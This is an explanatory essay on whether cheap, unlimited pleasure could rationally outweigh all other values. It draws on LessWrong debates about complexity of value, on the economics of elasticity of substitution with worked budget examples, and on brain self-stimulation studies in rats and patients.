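# Whether cheap, unlimited pleasure could rationally outweigh all other values

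## The argument that cheap pleasure wins

The argument that cheap pleasure wins starts from how people normally get pleasure, which is through events such as a meal, a friendship or a finished piece of work. These take time and money, and they often fail. Suppose somebody could produce the pleasant feeling directly, with a drug, an electrode or some device that nobody has yet built, at a small fraction of the price. An agent that wants as much value as possible from limited means would then seem to have reason to buy the feeling and skip the event. The same reasoning applies to each further dollar, until nothing is left for knowledge, friendship, art or anything else the agent cares about.

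This result would hardly surprise a hedonist, someone who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a being and pain the only thing bad in itself. But the argument is also meant for pluralists, who hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and pleasure, are each good in themselves. According to the argument, the result follows even if a pluralist gives pleasure a modest place among these goods, provided that pleasure is the only one that takes few resources to produce and never runs out. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, debated this version in 2010 and 2011.

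### Five premises

The reasoning needs all of the following:

1. Cheapness: producing pleasure directly costs less per unit of value than producing anything else the agent cares about.
2. No limit: the agent can go on producing pleasure, and gaining value from it, for as long as it has resources.
3. Adding up: amounts of pleasure sum to a total, and that total can exceed the worth of any amount of other goods.
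4. Full weight: directly produced pleasure is a genuine terminal value, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake, and it counts for as much as the same pleasure from a real event.
5. Maximising: a rational agent always picks the option with the greatest total value by its own measure.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of resources. Producing one unit of value takes ten units of resources if the agent pursues friendship and one unit if it produces pleasure directly. Using all the resources for friendship yields 100 units of value, using them all for pleasure yields 1,000, and any mixture yields an amount in between. A maximiser, the kind of agent the fifth premise describes, would therefore produce only pleasure.

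The argument depends on each of its premises. If friendship were cheaper than pleasure, the agent would buy friendship. If pleasure ran out after 50 units, the agent would spend 50 on it and have 950 left for friends. If no quantity of pleasure could match a friendship, comparing 1,000 with 100 would be meaningless. If pleasure from a wire counted for only a twentieth of ordinary pleasure, a unit of value from it would cost twenty, and friendship at ten would be the better buy. If reason permits an agent to settle for less than the maximum, the agent may keep its friends without making a mistake.

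A low enough cost can make up for a low weight, though. If direct pleasure has a twentieth of the weight of friendship, it still wins if it costs a two-hundredth as much. A critic therefore has to show that artificial pleasure is worth nothing, or that it is worth less than the real thing by a larger factor than it is cheaper, not just that it is worth less.

Writers on LessWrong tended to assert that pleasure would be cheap without showing it. In an early example, the post *My main problem with utilitarianism*, the writer saw only one realistic way to raise global happiness by much: "directly hacking happiness function in brain", so that people become happy with what they already have. The writer suggested drugs, activities and memes as possible means but gave no figures for any of them. Whether such methods work, and what they would cost, are factual questions that reasoning about values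 cannot settle.

The maximising premise has a more respected source, expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces as an account of how to choose rationally when you are unsure what your acts will bring about. For each act, an agent multiplies the value, or utility, of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest sum. This rule contains no preference for pleasure, although utilitarians use it and many of them have been hedonists. The essay *Expected Utility Maximization* explains that the rule produces a form of utilitarianism when combined with an equal concern for everybody's welfare, but works just as well with values that no utilitarian would accept. A pluralist can therefore be a maximiser, and the rule gives no reason to value pleasure to anyone who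 did not already value it.

### Three senses of "outweigh"

"Pleasure outweighs everything else" can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of support.

It can mean that pleasure supplies most of the total value, which is compatible with a fairly ordinary life. Suppose instead that the first 100 units of resources spent on friendship yield 300 units of value, and further spending on friendship adds nothing. Each unit spent on pleasure still yields one unit of value. The best plan is then to spend 100 on friendship and 900 on pleasure, for a total of 1,200, against 1,000 for pleasure alone. Pleasure supplies three quarters of the value. If the budget rises to a million, pleasure supplies more than 99.9 per cent of it, but the agent still spends 100 on friendship and would lose value by stopping.

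A stronger claim is that pleasure receives all the resources, as it did in the original example. This claim requires the cheapness premise to hold without exception. Direct pleasure must yield more value per unit of resources than any alternative, from the first unit to the last, whatever the agent already has. In the altered example, the premise fails for the first few friends and holds after that, so the agent still spends some resources on those friends.

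The strongest claim is that the other values are no longer worth pursuing at all. An agent that spends its whole budget on pleasure need not believe this. It would gladly accept a friendship that used none of its budget, and it gives up friends because they take too many resources. The five premises don't imply that a value is worthless if pursuing it takes many resources. That conclusion also requires hedonism, or something close to it. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Complexity of Value*, an agent that cares about happiness but not freedom would most prefer a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. A weak agent of this kind might still promote some freedom, because a little freedom makes people a little happier, but a powerful one would find more effective means and drop freedom altogether.

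### Theories of well-being and kinds of pleasure

How readily someone grants the full-weight premise depends on what they think makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families. Under hedonism, well-being consists entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain. Under desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not it feels pleasant. Under objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are common entries, and pleasure is usually included. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, consciousness and activity, health and strength, pleasures of all or certain kinds, happiness and truth.

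A hedonist accepts the premise, because on that view a pleasure's source makes no difference to its worth. An objective list theorist can agree that pleasure is good but deny that cheap pleasure counts as much as pleasure taken in something real. Desire theorists can reply that artificial pleasure is good for a person only to the extent that the person wants it, and that many people don't. But they face a similar problem, because changing people's desires to fit the world also satisfies those desires, and may take far fewer resources than changing the world. An agent that maximises satisfied desires might then do best by giving people desires that almost anything would satisfy.

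The word "pleasure" can refer to two different things. One is a pleasant bodily sensation and nothing more, which an electric current in the right part of the brain might cause. The other is a simulated life, in which a person seems to have friends, do work and overcome difficulties in a world that doesn't exist. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined this second kind in his experience machine, a device that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

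A convincing simulated life needs a vast amount of detail that a bare sensation of pleasure does not, so the cheapness premise looks most plausible for the sensation. But a pluralist could find a good deal of value in the simulated life and very little in the sensation. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity Based Moral Values* held that most people would respect a life spent happily trying to break encryption codes, even though the happiness comes from "really difficult nonsense". Someone in a simulation could do that same work, with reasoning as real as it is outside, whereas someone who has only the sensation does no reasoning. Evidence that people value simulated lives is therefore weak evidence that they value the bare sensation.

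### The debate of 2010 and 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, argued in 2007 essays against reducing all value to one thing. In *Fake Utility Functions* he mocked people who believe they have found the "One Great Moral Principle" from which every other value follows. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* he accepted that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denied that happiness is their only reason for doing it. If it were, he argued, it would be hard to explain how anyone could care about another person's happiness except as a means to feeling good themselves. LessWrong readers came to use the name "complexity of value" for the general position that human preferences can't be reduced to one or a few simple rules.

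Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on the site, accepted this thesis but questioned the conclusions people drew from it. His post "Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome" (30 January 2010) describes an alien that has all the values of a typical human and also wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The alien gives this goal orders of magnitude more utility than any of its others. As long as the goal is out of reach, the alien behaves much like anybody else. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the future of the universe turns out rather simple, even though the alien's values are as complex as a human's.

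Some readers doubted that the outcome would be simple, since an agent would have to build enormously complicated technology to convert a universe. They are probably right, but this barely weakens Wei Dai's point, because hardly anyone values such technology for its own sake.

Wei Dai stipulated that orgasmium matters most to the alien, so the result follows from how much the alien values it, not from how few resources it takes to produce. For humans, he suggested instead that most values do not scale well with resources, so somebody with a galaxy could easily satisfy nearly all of them. A few values might keep absorbing resources indefinitely, and those would then largely shape the future, even if nobody had ranked them highest beforehand. He did not name pleasure as one of them. He was unsure whether human values are like this at all, and he added that a future shaped by a few values need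 not be a simple one.

Wei Dai suggested that if only a few values scale, people could get almost everything they want from an AI that has just those values, and avoid the hard job of specifying the rest. He added that this requires values to interact additively, with each contributing its own amount to the total. If a value that does not scale multiplies one that does, leaving it out could ruin the total, so the AI would need it too. He also hesitated to publish the idea, because he thought underestimating the complexity of human values was arguably the greater danger.

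The question of how easily a value can be realised entered the debate on 19 June 2011, when a user called XiXiDu posted *Utility Maximization and Complex Values*, a short request for help. XiXiDu wrote that a maximiser cannot tell one unit of utility from another and can only try to get more of them. If one of its many values had the "best cost-value ratio", that value might outweigh all the others. XiXiDu considered assigning new utilities to the values or discounting the one that threatens to take over, but thought that either would make the agent inconsistent. The post ends with two separate worries. The agent might replace its complex values with a single terminal goal, or a narrow set of easily realised values might come to dominate its decisions. The second could happen even if the agent kept every value it started with.

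The opening post does not mention pleasure. One commenter asked for an example and tried two, a taste for tea and cream scones and the preferences that go with making babies, but found that neither illustrated the idea very well. A reply, evidently by XiXiDu, offered the human desire for pleasant bodily sensations. According to the reply, physics suggests it should be "much more efficient to cause them unconditionally" than to bring them about through achievement. People's fondness for films and daydreams is given as evidence that they already value fictitious sensations, so the value of such sensations is not negligible. The reply concludes that if only one value can be realised without limit, it needs to yield just one unit of utility each time to outweigh the rest, as long as realising it takes few enough resources.

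That reply contains all five premises, though some are only half stated. The appeal to physics includes no cost estimate. Films and daydreams are poor evidence for the value of a bare sensation because they have plots and people, which makes them much closer to a simulated life.

XiXiDu rejected wireheading, the direct production of pleasure or reward signals in a brain, but wanted to know what could justify rejecting it. The difficulty was how to weigh new goals against existing ones. A stone-age hunter who hears an opera for the first time has to decide how much it matters compared with his other aims. If he picks a number by introspection, the number seems arbitrary. If he measures everything in pleasant sensation, he has a common unit, but maximising it leads to wireheading. XiXiDu noticed that this measure leaves out much of what people care about, because a person's good feelings do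 not grow in proportion to the number of people they help. Counting the people saved instead of the sensations still makes a single goal override all others.

The dilemma assumes that utility has to measure some physical quantity. Others in the thread did not share this assumption, and several answered that utility numbers just represent how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. The hunter can rank the opera above a day's hunting without finding any ingredient that both contain. This removes one reason for adopting pleasure as the universal unit. But the argument that pleasure wins because it takes so little to produce applies just as well to an agent that has many values and represents them accurately.

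Another commenter tried to dismiss cost as well, arguing that an agent that cares about costs already has low cost among its values, so learning what things cost changes nothing. But an agent with fixed values can still discover that a different action serves them best, and XiXiDu's question requires only that discovery.

The most effective replies challenged how the argument combines values. One commenter pointed out that watching a film could be the best part of someone's day without making them want to watch films all day, because each further fictitious experience may add less and make them want a real one more. Another blamed treating utility as a weighted sum, which implies that an agent that gets the most value for its resources from kittens will go on acquiring kittens forever.

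## How a maximiser divides resources among several values

The commenter who brought up the kittens also described an agent that values pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge. The agent assigns a value of 100 to each unit of pleasure, 50 to each kitten and 25 to each unit of mathematical knowledge. A unit of pleasure costs $10, a kitten $1 and a unit of mathematical knowledge $20.

Suppose the agent is a maximiser with $600 and wants all three goods for their own sake. What it buys depends on how the amounts of each good combine into a total. Under some ways of combining them, the agent could spend only a small part of the money on pleasure even if pleasure cost almost nothing.

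### Adding the values up

The commenter's agent uses a weighted sum, which means it multiplies each amount by its weight and adds the results. A dollar yields 10 units of value when spent on pleasure, because $10 buys a unit of pleasure worth 100. It yields 50 when spent on kittens and 1.25 when spent on mathematics. These figures stay the same however much the agent already has, so it never has a reason to divide its money. It spends everything on kittens and buys 600, for a total value of 30,000. If it moved $10 from kittens to pleasure, it would lose 500 and gain 100.

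Economists call this a corner solution, meaning that the best plan lies at the edge of the agent's options, where it has none of at least one good. Pleasure gets nothing here, despite having the highest weight of the three, because the agent buys the good with the highest weight per dollar. That good is kittens as long as pleasure costs more than $2. At exactly $2, the agent is indifferent to how it splits the money between the two. At $1.99, it spends all $600 on pleasure and buys no kittens.

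People shop like this when two goods serve the same purpose. Someone who can't taste the difference between potatoes from two farms buys whichever are cheaper, even by one cent. Few people treat friendship and pleasure that way. The argument that cheap pleasure outweighs all other values nonetheless relies on a weighted sum, since it compares how much value each unit of resources yields and treats those yields as constant.

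One LessWrong participant argued that a maximiser naturally concentrates on a single thing, since companies resemble rational maximisers more closely than people do and most companies make a narrow range of products. Somebody replied that specialists trade. A firm that makes only nails sells them, and its owners spend the proceeds on other things, such as food and holidays. Specialising in production is therefore compatible with wanting any number of things. The agent with $600, however, is buying what it wants for its own sake, so it would not go on to trade its 600 kittens for anything else.

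### Multiplying them

The same commenter proposed a product in place of the sum: pleasure cubed, times kittens squared, times mathematics. The exponents now serve as the weights. One per cent more pleasure raises the product by about 3 per cent, one per cent more kittens by about 2 per cent, and one per cent more mathematics by 1 per cent.

If an agent has 100 kittens and two units of mathematics, one more kitten raises the total by about 2 per cent, whereas one more unit of mathematics raises it by 50 per cent. The commenter left prices out of this comparison. The $20 that buys a unit of mathematics would also buy 20 kittens, which would raise the total by 44 per cent, so mathematics is only slightly the better buy.

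Under the best plan, the last dollar spent on each good raises the total by the same percentage. If the agent already spends $300 on pleasure, another dollar buys one three-hundredth more pleasure, which raises the total by 1 per cent because pleasure has an exponent of three. Adding a dollar to $200 for kittens or to $100 for mathematics also raises the total by 1 per cent. So the agent divides its $600 in the ratio of the exponents, 3:2:1, and gets 30 units of pleasure, 200 kittens and five units of mathematics.

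The prices don't affect that calculation, only how much the agent gets for its $300. If the price of pleasure falls from $10 to one cent, the agent still spends half its money on it and gets 30,000 units instead of 30. It still has as many kittens and knows as much mathematics as before.

The agent has no reason to spend more on pleasure when it becomes cheaper, because the low price also applies to the pleasure it was already buying. If it moved the $100 for mathematics into pleasure, it would have a third more pleasure, whether that meant ten extra units or 10,000. The extra pleasure would multiply the total by about 2.4, but having no mathematics would multiply it by zero.

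Having none of any one good would multiply the total by zero, so the agent never gives up any of the three completely. But it would give up almost all of its mathematics for enough pleasure. Ten times as much pleasure would multiply the total by 1,000, so the agent would accept a cut in its mathematics from five units to a two-hundredth of a unit in exchange. It can't make this trade in the shop, because the money it spends on mathematics could never buy ten times the pleasure it already has.

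A reader objected that there is no more reason for human values to form a product than a sum, and that nothing else about humans is mathematically elegant. The commenter agreed, and said a product is just one way to represent the sense that each value matters. Another participant noted that only a product makes the total rise in proportion to each value when the others stay constant. That participant doubted that people's values have this property in general but thought it could be a useful approximation.

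There is less difference between the product and the sum than the exchange suggests. Take the logarithm of the product, and the total becomes

3 · ln(pleasure) + 2 · ln(kittens) + ln(mathematics).

The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so an agent that maximises this sum ranks every plan as it did before and buys the same 30 units, 200 kittens and five units. The sum differs from the original in its marginal values. A good's marginal value is what one more unit of it adds, given how much there already is. One more unit of pleasure adds about a tenth when there are already 30 units, and about a ten-thousandth when there are 30,000.

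When the agent knows what its money will buy, the reply that values multiply rather than add therefore amounts to saying that each further pleasure is worth less than the one before, together with a claim about how fast the worth falls. The agent can also remain a maximiser of one quantity. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion explained that an agent maximising log(happiness) + log(preference fulfilment) has one utility function, not two kinds of utility. XiXiDu worried that a maximiser cannot tell one unit of utility from another. This agent can't either, but it still buys mathematics because a unit of mathematics and its thirty-thousandth unit of pleasure add different amounts of utility.

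The two versions divide a known budget in the same way, but they differ in their attitude to risk. An agent might be offered a coin toss that will either raise its pleasure by half or cut it by half, with everything else unchanged. If it maximises the expected value of the product, it will accept, because winning multiplies the total by 3.375, losing multiplies it by 0.125, and the average of these is 1.75. If it maximises the expected value of the logarithm, it will refuse, because the average change in its total is about −0.43.

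### How readily one good replaces another

Many agents fall between one that shifts all its spending over a one-cent price difference and one that ignores prices. Economists place them on a scale using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily an agent replaces one good with another when their relative prices change. *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (Bergstrom, 2015) defines it for a firm that buys two inputs. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs the firm uses, divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their prices, ignoring the minus sign. Bergstrom notes that the measure is also useful for describing utility functions, with goods in place of inputs.

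The simplest case is one in which the elasticity, written σ, is the same everywhere. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow explored such functions in 1961. For an amount x of pleasure and an amount y of some other good, the total is

V = (λ₁ · x^ρ + λ₂ · y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The λs are weights. If ρ is 1, the function is the weighted sum and σ is infinite. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches a product and σ approaches 1; Bergstrom proves this limit. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1. As ρ approaches negative infinity, σ approaches 0, and in the limit the agent wants the goods in fixed proportions, as people want left and right shoes.

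How the agent spends its money follows in a few steps. At the best plan, the marginal values of the two goods stand in the same ratio as their prices, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving a dollar. Let r be the weight of pleasure divided by the weight of the other good, and p the price of pleasure divided by the price of the other good. For this function the condition is r · (x/y)^(−1/σ) = p, which gives x/y = (r/p)^σ. To turn the ratio of amounts into a ratio of spending, multiply by p:

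R = r^σ · p^(1 − σ).

Here R is the money spent on pleasure divided by the money spent on the other good, so pleasure's share of the budget is R/(1 + R). With more than two goods, each good's share is proportional to its weight raised to the power σ, multiplied by its price raised to the power 1 − σ.

As the price of pleasure falls towards zero, σ determines what happens to pleasure's share of the budget. If σ is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − σ is negative, so R grows without limit and the share approaches the whole budget. If σ equals 1, the price has no effect and the weights alone determine the share. If σ is less than 1, both R and the share shrink towards zero.

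To see why the turning point is at an elasticity of 1, suppose the price of pleasure halves and the agent keeps spending the same amount on it. The agent now has twice as much pleasure, and a dollar buys twice as many further units as before. If doubling the amount halves the worth of a further unit relative to a unit of the other good, as it does at an elasticity of 1, a dollar spent on pleasure does as much as before and the agent can leave its spending alone. If the worth falls by less than half, the agent should move money into pleasure, and if it falls by more than half, the agent should take money out. Doubling the amount leaves a further unit with 71 per cent of its former worth at an elasticity of 2, and 25 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5.

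An agent that gives two goods equal weight and faces equal prices splits its money evenly, whatever its elasticity. If pleasure becomes a hundred times cheaper than the other good, the split depends on the elasticity. At σ = 2, R is 100 and pleasure takes about 99 per cent of the budget. At σ = 0.5, R is 0.1 and pleasure takes about 9 per cent. The agent with the low elasticity still has more pleasure than before, and ten times as many units of it as of the other good. But its spending on the other good has risen from 50 to 91 per cent of its budget, so it has more of that good too.

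The commenter's weights and prices give the following plans for $600, with pleasure first at $10 and then at one cent:

| Elasticity σ | Price of pleasure | Spent on pleasure | Spent on kittens | Spent on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (weighted sum) | $10 | $0 | $600 | $0 |
| Infinite (weighted sum) | $0.01 | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $10 | $170 | $425 | $5 |
| 2 | $0.01 | $598.48 | $1.50 | $0.02 |
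| 1 (product) | $10 | $343 | $171 | $86 |
| 1 (product) | $0.01 | $343 | $171 | $86 |
| 0.5 | $10 | $311 | $69 | $220 |
| 0.5 | $0.01 | $20 | $139 | $441 |

The split differs from the 3 : 2 : 1 of the commenter's own product because the product here uses the weights 100, 50 and 25 as its exponents. At an elasticity of 0.5 and the original prices, mathematics gets more than a third of the money despite having the lowest weight, because it has the highest price and the agent doesn't want to go short of it.

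Unless σ = 1, a low enough price for pleasure matters more than the weights. Suppose pleasure has only a hundredth of the weight of the other good. An agent with σ = 2 will still spend most of its money on pleasure once pleasure is more than 10,000 times cheaper. Any elasticity above 1 has such a threshold, however small the weight, so a pluralist can't rely on a small weight to stop pleasure from taking most of the budget. If the elasticity is below 1, even a pleasure with a hundred times the weight of the other good gets a tiny share of the budget once it is cheap enough.

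Philosophers have described this structure without the algebra. In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) asks whether a pluralist can avoid the conclusion that a life of intense mindless pleasures, like those of eating chocolate or rolling in the mud, might be ideal. Simple pluralism may not, because intense enough pleasure could make up for everything the life lacks. Hurka thinks pluralism may do better with a "balancing" structure, in which the relative value of two goods depends on how much of each a person already has. If someone has far more pleasure than knowledge, a little more knowledge then improves their life more than a large increase in pleasure would.

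Hurka admits that balancing may not solve the problem, since a life with an immense amount of pleasure and no knowledge or achievement could still in theory be ideal. Whether it could depends on the elasticity, σ. Suppose pleasure and mathematics have equal weights adding up to 1, so a life with 100 units of each has a total of 100. At σ = 2, a life with 400 units of pleasure and no mathematics has the same total, and one with 401 is better. At σ = 1, a life without mathematics has a total of zero regardless of its pleasure. At σ = 0.5, the total is always less than twice the amount of mathematics, so a life with 50 units of mathematics stays below 100 however much pleasure it contains. All three agents balance in Hurka's sense, but only the one with σ = 2 can end up with only pleasure.

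The formula does not explain why anyone's values should have a low elasticity. A philosopher might say that pleasure is worth having only together with something worth enjoying, but would need to argue for that separately.

### When pleasure never loses its value

An agent with a constant elasticity divides a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. This case doesn't cover the pattern Wei Dai suggested for human values, in which most are easily satisfied and a few are not. An agent that fits the pattern has a satiable value, which it can almost fully realise with limited resources, and an unbounded value, whose total grows past any limit if the agent produces enough of the good.

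The simplest example has pleasure as the unbounded value and mathematics as the other:

V = w · x + a · ln(y).

Each unit of pleasure adds the same amount w, however many units there are. With y units of mathematics, another adds about a/y, so the thousandth unit is worth about a thousandth of the first. The logarithm also has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that further mathematics eventually adds almost no value. Suppose a unit of pleasure costs c dollars and a unit of mathematics costs $1, rather than $20, to simplify the arithmetic.

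A dollar spent on pleasure always yields w/c. A dollar spent on mathematics yields a/y, which is large at first and then falls. The agent therefore begins with mathematics and switches when the two are equal, at

y = a · c/w.

The agent spends everything after that on pleasure. With w = 1 and a = 100, it buys 100 units of mathematics when pleasure costs $1, but only one unit of mathematics when pleasure costs one cent.

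The budget doesn't appear in the formula. When pleasure costs $1 a unit, an agent with $60 spends all of it on mathematics because it hasn't reached the switching point, and an observer might take it for a dedicated mathematician. An agent with $1,000 buys 100 units of mathematics and 900 of pleasure, and one with a billion dollars also buys 100 units of mathematics. If the price of pleasure then falls to one cent, the billionaire buys only one unit of mathematics and spends the other $999,999,999 on pleasure. It could afford the other 99 units of mathematics for about a ten-millionth of its wealth, but each of those dollars yields 100 units of value if spent on pleasure and at most about 69 if spent on mathematics.

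So in this case, having more resources doesn't restore the values an agent gave up when pleasure began to require fewer resources. The same loss can happen in the earlier example of an agent that kept its friends at any budget. There, friendship yields three units of value per unit of resources until no more friendship is available, and pleasure yields one. If pleasure comes to yield more than three units, the agent will give up its friends.

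Whether the agent always buys some mathematics depends on the form of the mathematics term. With ln(y), the first tiny amount is worth more per dollar than anything else, so the agent always buys some. With a · ln(1 + y), the first amount has a finite value per dollar, and the agent buys a · c/w − 1 units. This is 99 units when pleasure costs $1 and zero when it costs one cent. Buying no mathematics is a corner solution, though the rest of the plan hardly changes.

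The result also depends heavily on every unit of pleasure adding the same value. Suppose instead that each unit adds less than the last, so that x units add 2√x, while y units of mathematics still add 100 · ln(y). If both cost $1 a unit, an agent with $20,000 buys 10,000 units of each, and one with $1.1 million buys a million units of pleasure and 100,000 of mathematics. The richer agent spends a smaller share of its budget on mathematics, one eleventh instead of half, but buys ten times as much of it. Cheaper pleasure still reduces the amount of mathematics bought. At one cent a unit, the agent with $20,000 buys only about 1,365 units of mathematics, though it would now buy more if it had more money. Extra wealth adds no mathematics only if each further unit of pleasure is worth as much as the first.

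If pleasure is satiable too, its low price no longer crowds out other values and may even leave more money for them. If both goods have equal logarithmic value, the agent spends half its money on each, whatever the price or budget, just as it would if it maximised the product of the two quantities. With a hard limit on pleasure, a moderate fall in its price reduces spending on mathematics, but a larger fall raises that spending well above its original level. Suppose the agent has $1,000, each unit of pleasure adds 1 up to 5,000 units and nothing after that, and y units of mathematics are still worth 100 · ln(y). When pleasure costs $1 a unit, the agent spends $100 on mathematics. At 20 cents it spends only $20, because pleasure is now better value and the agent still can't afford enough to reach the limit. At ten cents it can buy all 5,000 units of pleasure for $500, and it spends the other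 $500 on mathematics. At one cent those 5,000 units cost $50, which leaves $950 for mathematics.

### What evidence could show which rule a person follows

In principle, one could find out how a person's values combine by changing prices and observing how the person reallocates money and time. If pleasure becomes cheaper and the person spends a larger share of the budget on it, the elasticity is above 1; if the share falls, it is below 1. A sudden switch of the whole budget at one price would suggest a weighted sum. An increase in the amount of pleasure doesn't distinguish these cases, because the amount increases in all the constant-elasticity cases above, except for a weighted sum that hasn't reached its switching price.

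This limits what can be learned from the history of leisure. Recreation prices and working hours have both fallen over the past century, and Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Cheap Thrills*, estimate from data on OECD countries that the fall in prices can explain a large fraction of the decline in hours. They also find that recreation prices have changed differently for different groups in the United States, which can account for much of the recent growth in leisure inequality there. People do seem to rearrange their lives on a large scale when enjoyment gets cheaper. But recreation includes football with friends and books about history, so a pluralist would count some of those extra hours as friendship or knowledge. An hour of paid work is also not the same as an hour spent pursuing some other value. The study is therefore very weak evidence about the elasticity between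 pleasure and everything else, though it is good evidence that the price of enjoyment matters.

Ordinary price changes are also too small to reveal much about the elasticity. For two goods of equal weight, a 10 per cent fall in the price of pleasure moves its share from 50 per cent to 52.6 per cent at σ = 2, and to 48.7 per cent at σ = 0.5. A modest measurement error could hide the difference. At a hundredth of the price, as calculated above, the shares are 99 per cent and 9 per cent. Anyone who uses today's shopping habits to predict what a person would do with nearly free pleasure also assumes that the elasticity stays constant over that whole range of prices, and it might not. For example, a person could readily swap an evening's reading for a film but refuse to swap their last friend for anything.

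A source of pleasure can yield less with use without pleasure itself becoming less valuable. A LessWrong commenter compared a good life to a fine dinner of many dishes, which is better than only the ice cream you like the most. That is true of dinners, but the tenth scoop of ice cream gives less pleasure than the first, so the example doesn't show that a unit of pleasure is worth less to somebody who has already had nine units. Boredom with films raises the same difficulty. A device that produced pleasure directly might avoid boredom, and then only a fall in the worth of pleasure itself would protect the other values. Measuring that fall would require holding the pleasantness of each experience constant and seeing whether the person wanted further ones less.

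Changes in income provide a separate test. Suppose someone's income doubles and prices stay the same. If the elasticity is constant, spending on every value doubles. If pleasure is unbounded and mathematics is satiable, a person past the switching point spends the entire raise on pleasure. The test doesn't work on someone still below that point, because they would spend the whole raise on mathematics, as would someone who didn't care about pleasure.

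Choices between gambles can show whether a person's values add up in the stricter sense that matters under uncertainty. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides between a life rich in both pleasure and mathematics and a life poor in both. In the second, it decides between a life rich only in pleasure and a life rich only in mathematics. An agent whose utility is a sum of separate terms, linear or curved, will be indifferent between the gambles, because each good has the same even chance of being plentiful in both. An agent that maximises the expected product of the two goods will prefer the first. If a plentiful good counts as 10 and a scarce one as 1, the first gamble is worth 50.5 on average and the second 10. Someone who mainly wants to avoid having neither good will choose the second.

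The most direct method is to ask how much pleasure would make up for losing all of something else. Someone who can name an amount, even a huge one, has values like those of the agent with an elasticity of 2, at least at that extreme, while someone who says no amount would do is closer to the agents at 1 or below. But the question is about amounts of pleasure that nobody has had, and people may say "no amount" because they can't imagine one large enough.

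## What direct stimulation of the brain produces

Researchers have been stimulating the brain's reward areas since the 1950s, so there is some evidence on whether stimulation can produce pleasure easily and without limit. Most of this evidence comes from rats and mice, which can't describe what they feel, and the rest comes from a small number of patients who could.

### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident at McGill University that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. In a 1956 article, excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that they had aimed an electrode at a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but missed. When they gave the rat a mild shock to the brain each time it entered one corner of its box, it kept going back there. They could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each step in the right direction with another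 shock.

In Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. The lever delivered current during a three-hour acquisition period and did nothing during a 30-minute extinction period, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. Counting intervals hides large differences in how often rats pressed, because a rat that presses once in 30 seconds scores the same as one that presses 50 times.

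Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, counted how often rats pressed a lever per hour. Once a rat had explored the box, it pressed an unrewarded lever about five times an hour or less. When pressing stimulated the front of the forebrain, the rat pressed about 200 times an hour. The rate was often about 5,000 for the posterior hypothalamus and up to 7,000 for one part of the midbrain. In an early sample of 76 electrode sites, stimulation made rats seek more of it at 36 sites, made them avoid it at 11, and had neither effect at the other 29.

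Olds and his colleagues also tested stimulation against food. They put a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received stimulation halfway down the right arm, where it always stopped, so it never reached the mash. In a later test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to get stimulation than hungry rats did to get food. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janice Lindy reported in 1965 that some rats starved themselves when they had only an hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation.

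But rats don't always prefer stimulation to other rewards. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, found that rats engaged more with a task when the reward was stimulation than when it was sugar pellets. When the rats could choose between the two, they either clearly preferred sugar or had no preference. So an animal can work harder for one reward and still not choose it over another.

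### What patients felt and chose

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, let two patients stimulate their own brains and described the results in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). One, a man with narcolepsy, carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks, and a counter recorded how often he pressed each button. The physiologist José Delgado recounts, in a book extracted as HedWeb's *Physical Control of the Mind*, that the man's favourite button stimulated the septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it whether or not he enjoyed it.

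Heath's other patient had epilepsy. He enjoyed septal stimulation too, but the button he pressed most often stimulated the middle of the thalamus and made him irritable. He said that it almost brought back a memory and that he kept pressing to try to recall it. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath later reported a much stronger response in a now notorious experiment, in which he tried to change a young man's sexual orientation. By Heath's account, the man stimulated himself into near-overwhelming euphoria and protested when staff disconnected the device. This is some of the best evidence that an electrode can produce intense pleasure, but it depends on the word of a researcher who hoped for that result.

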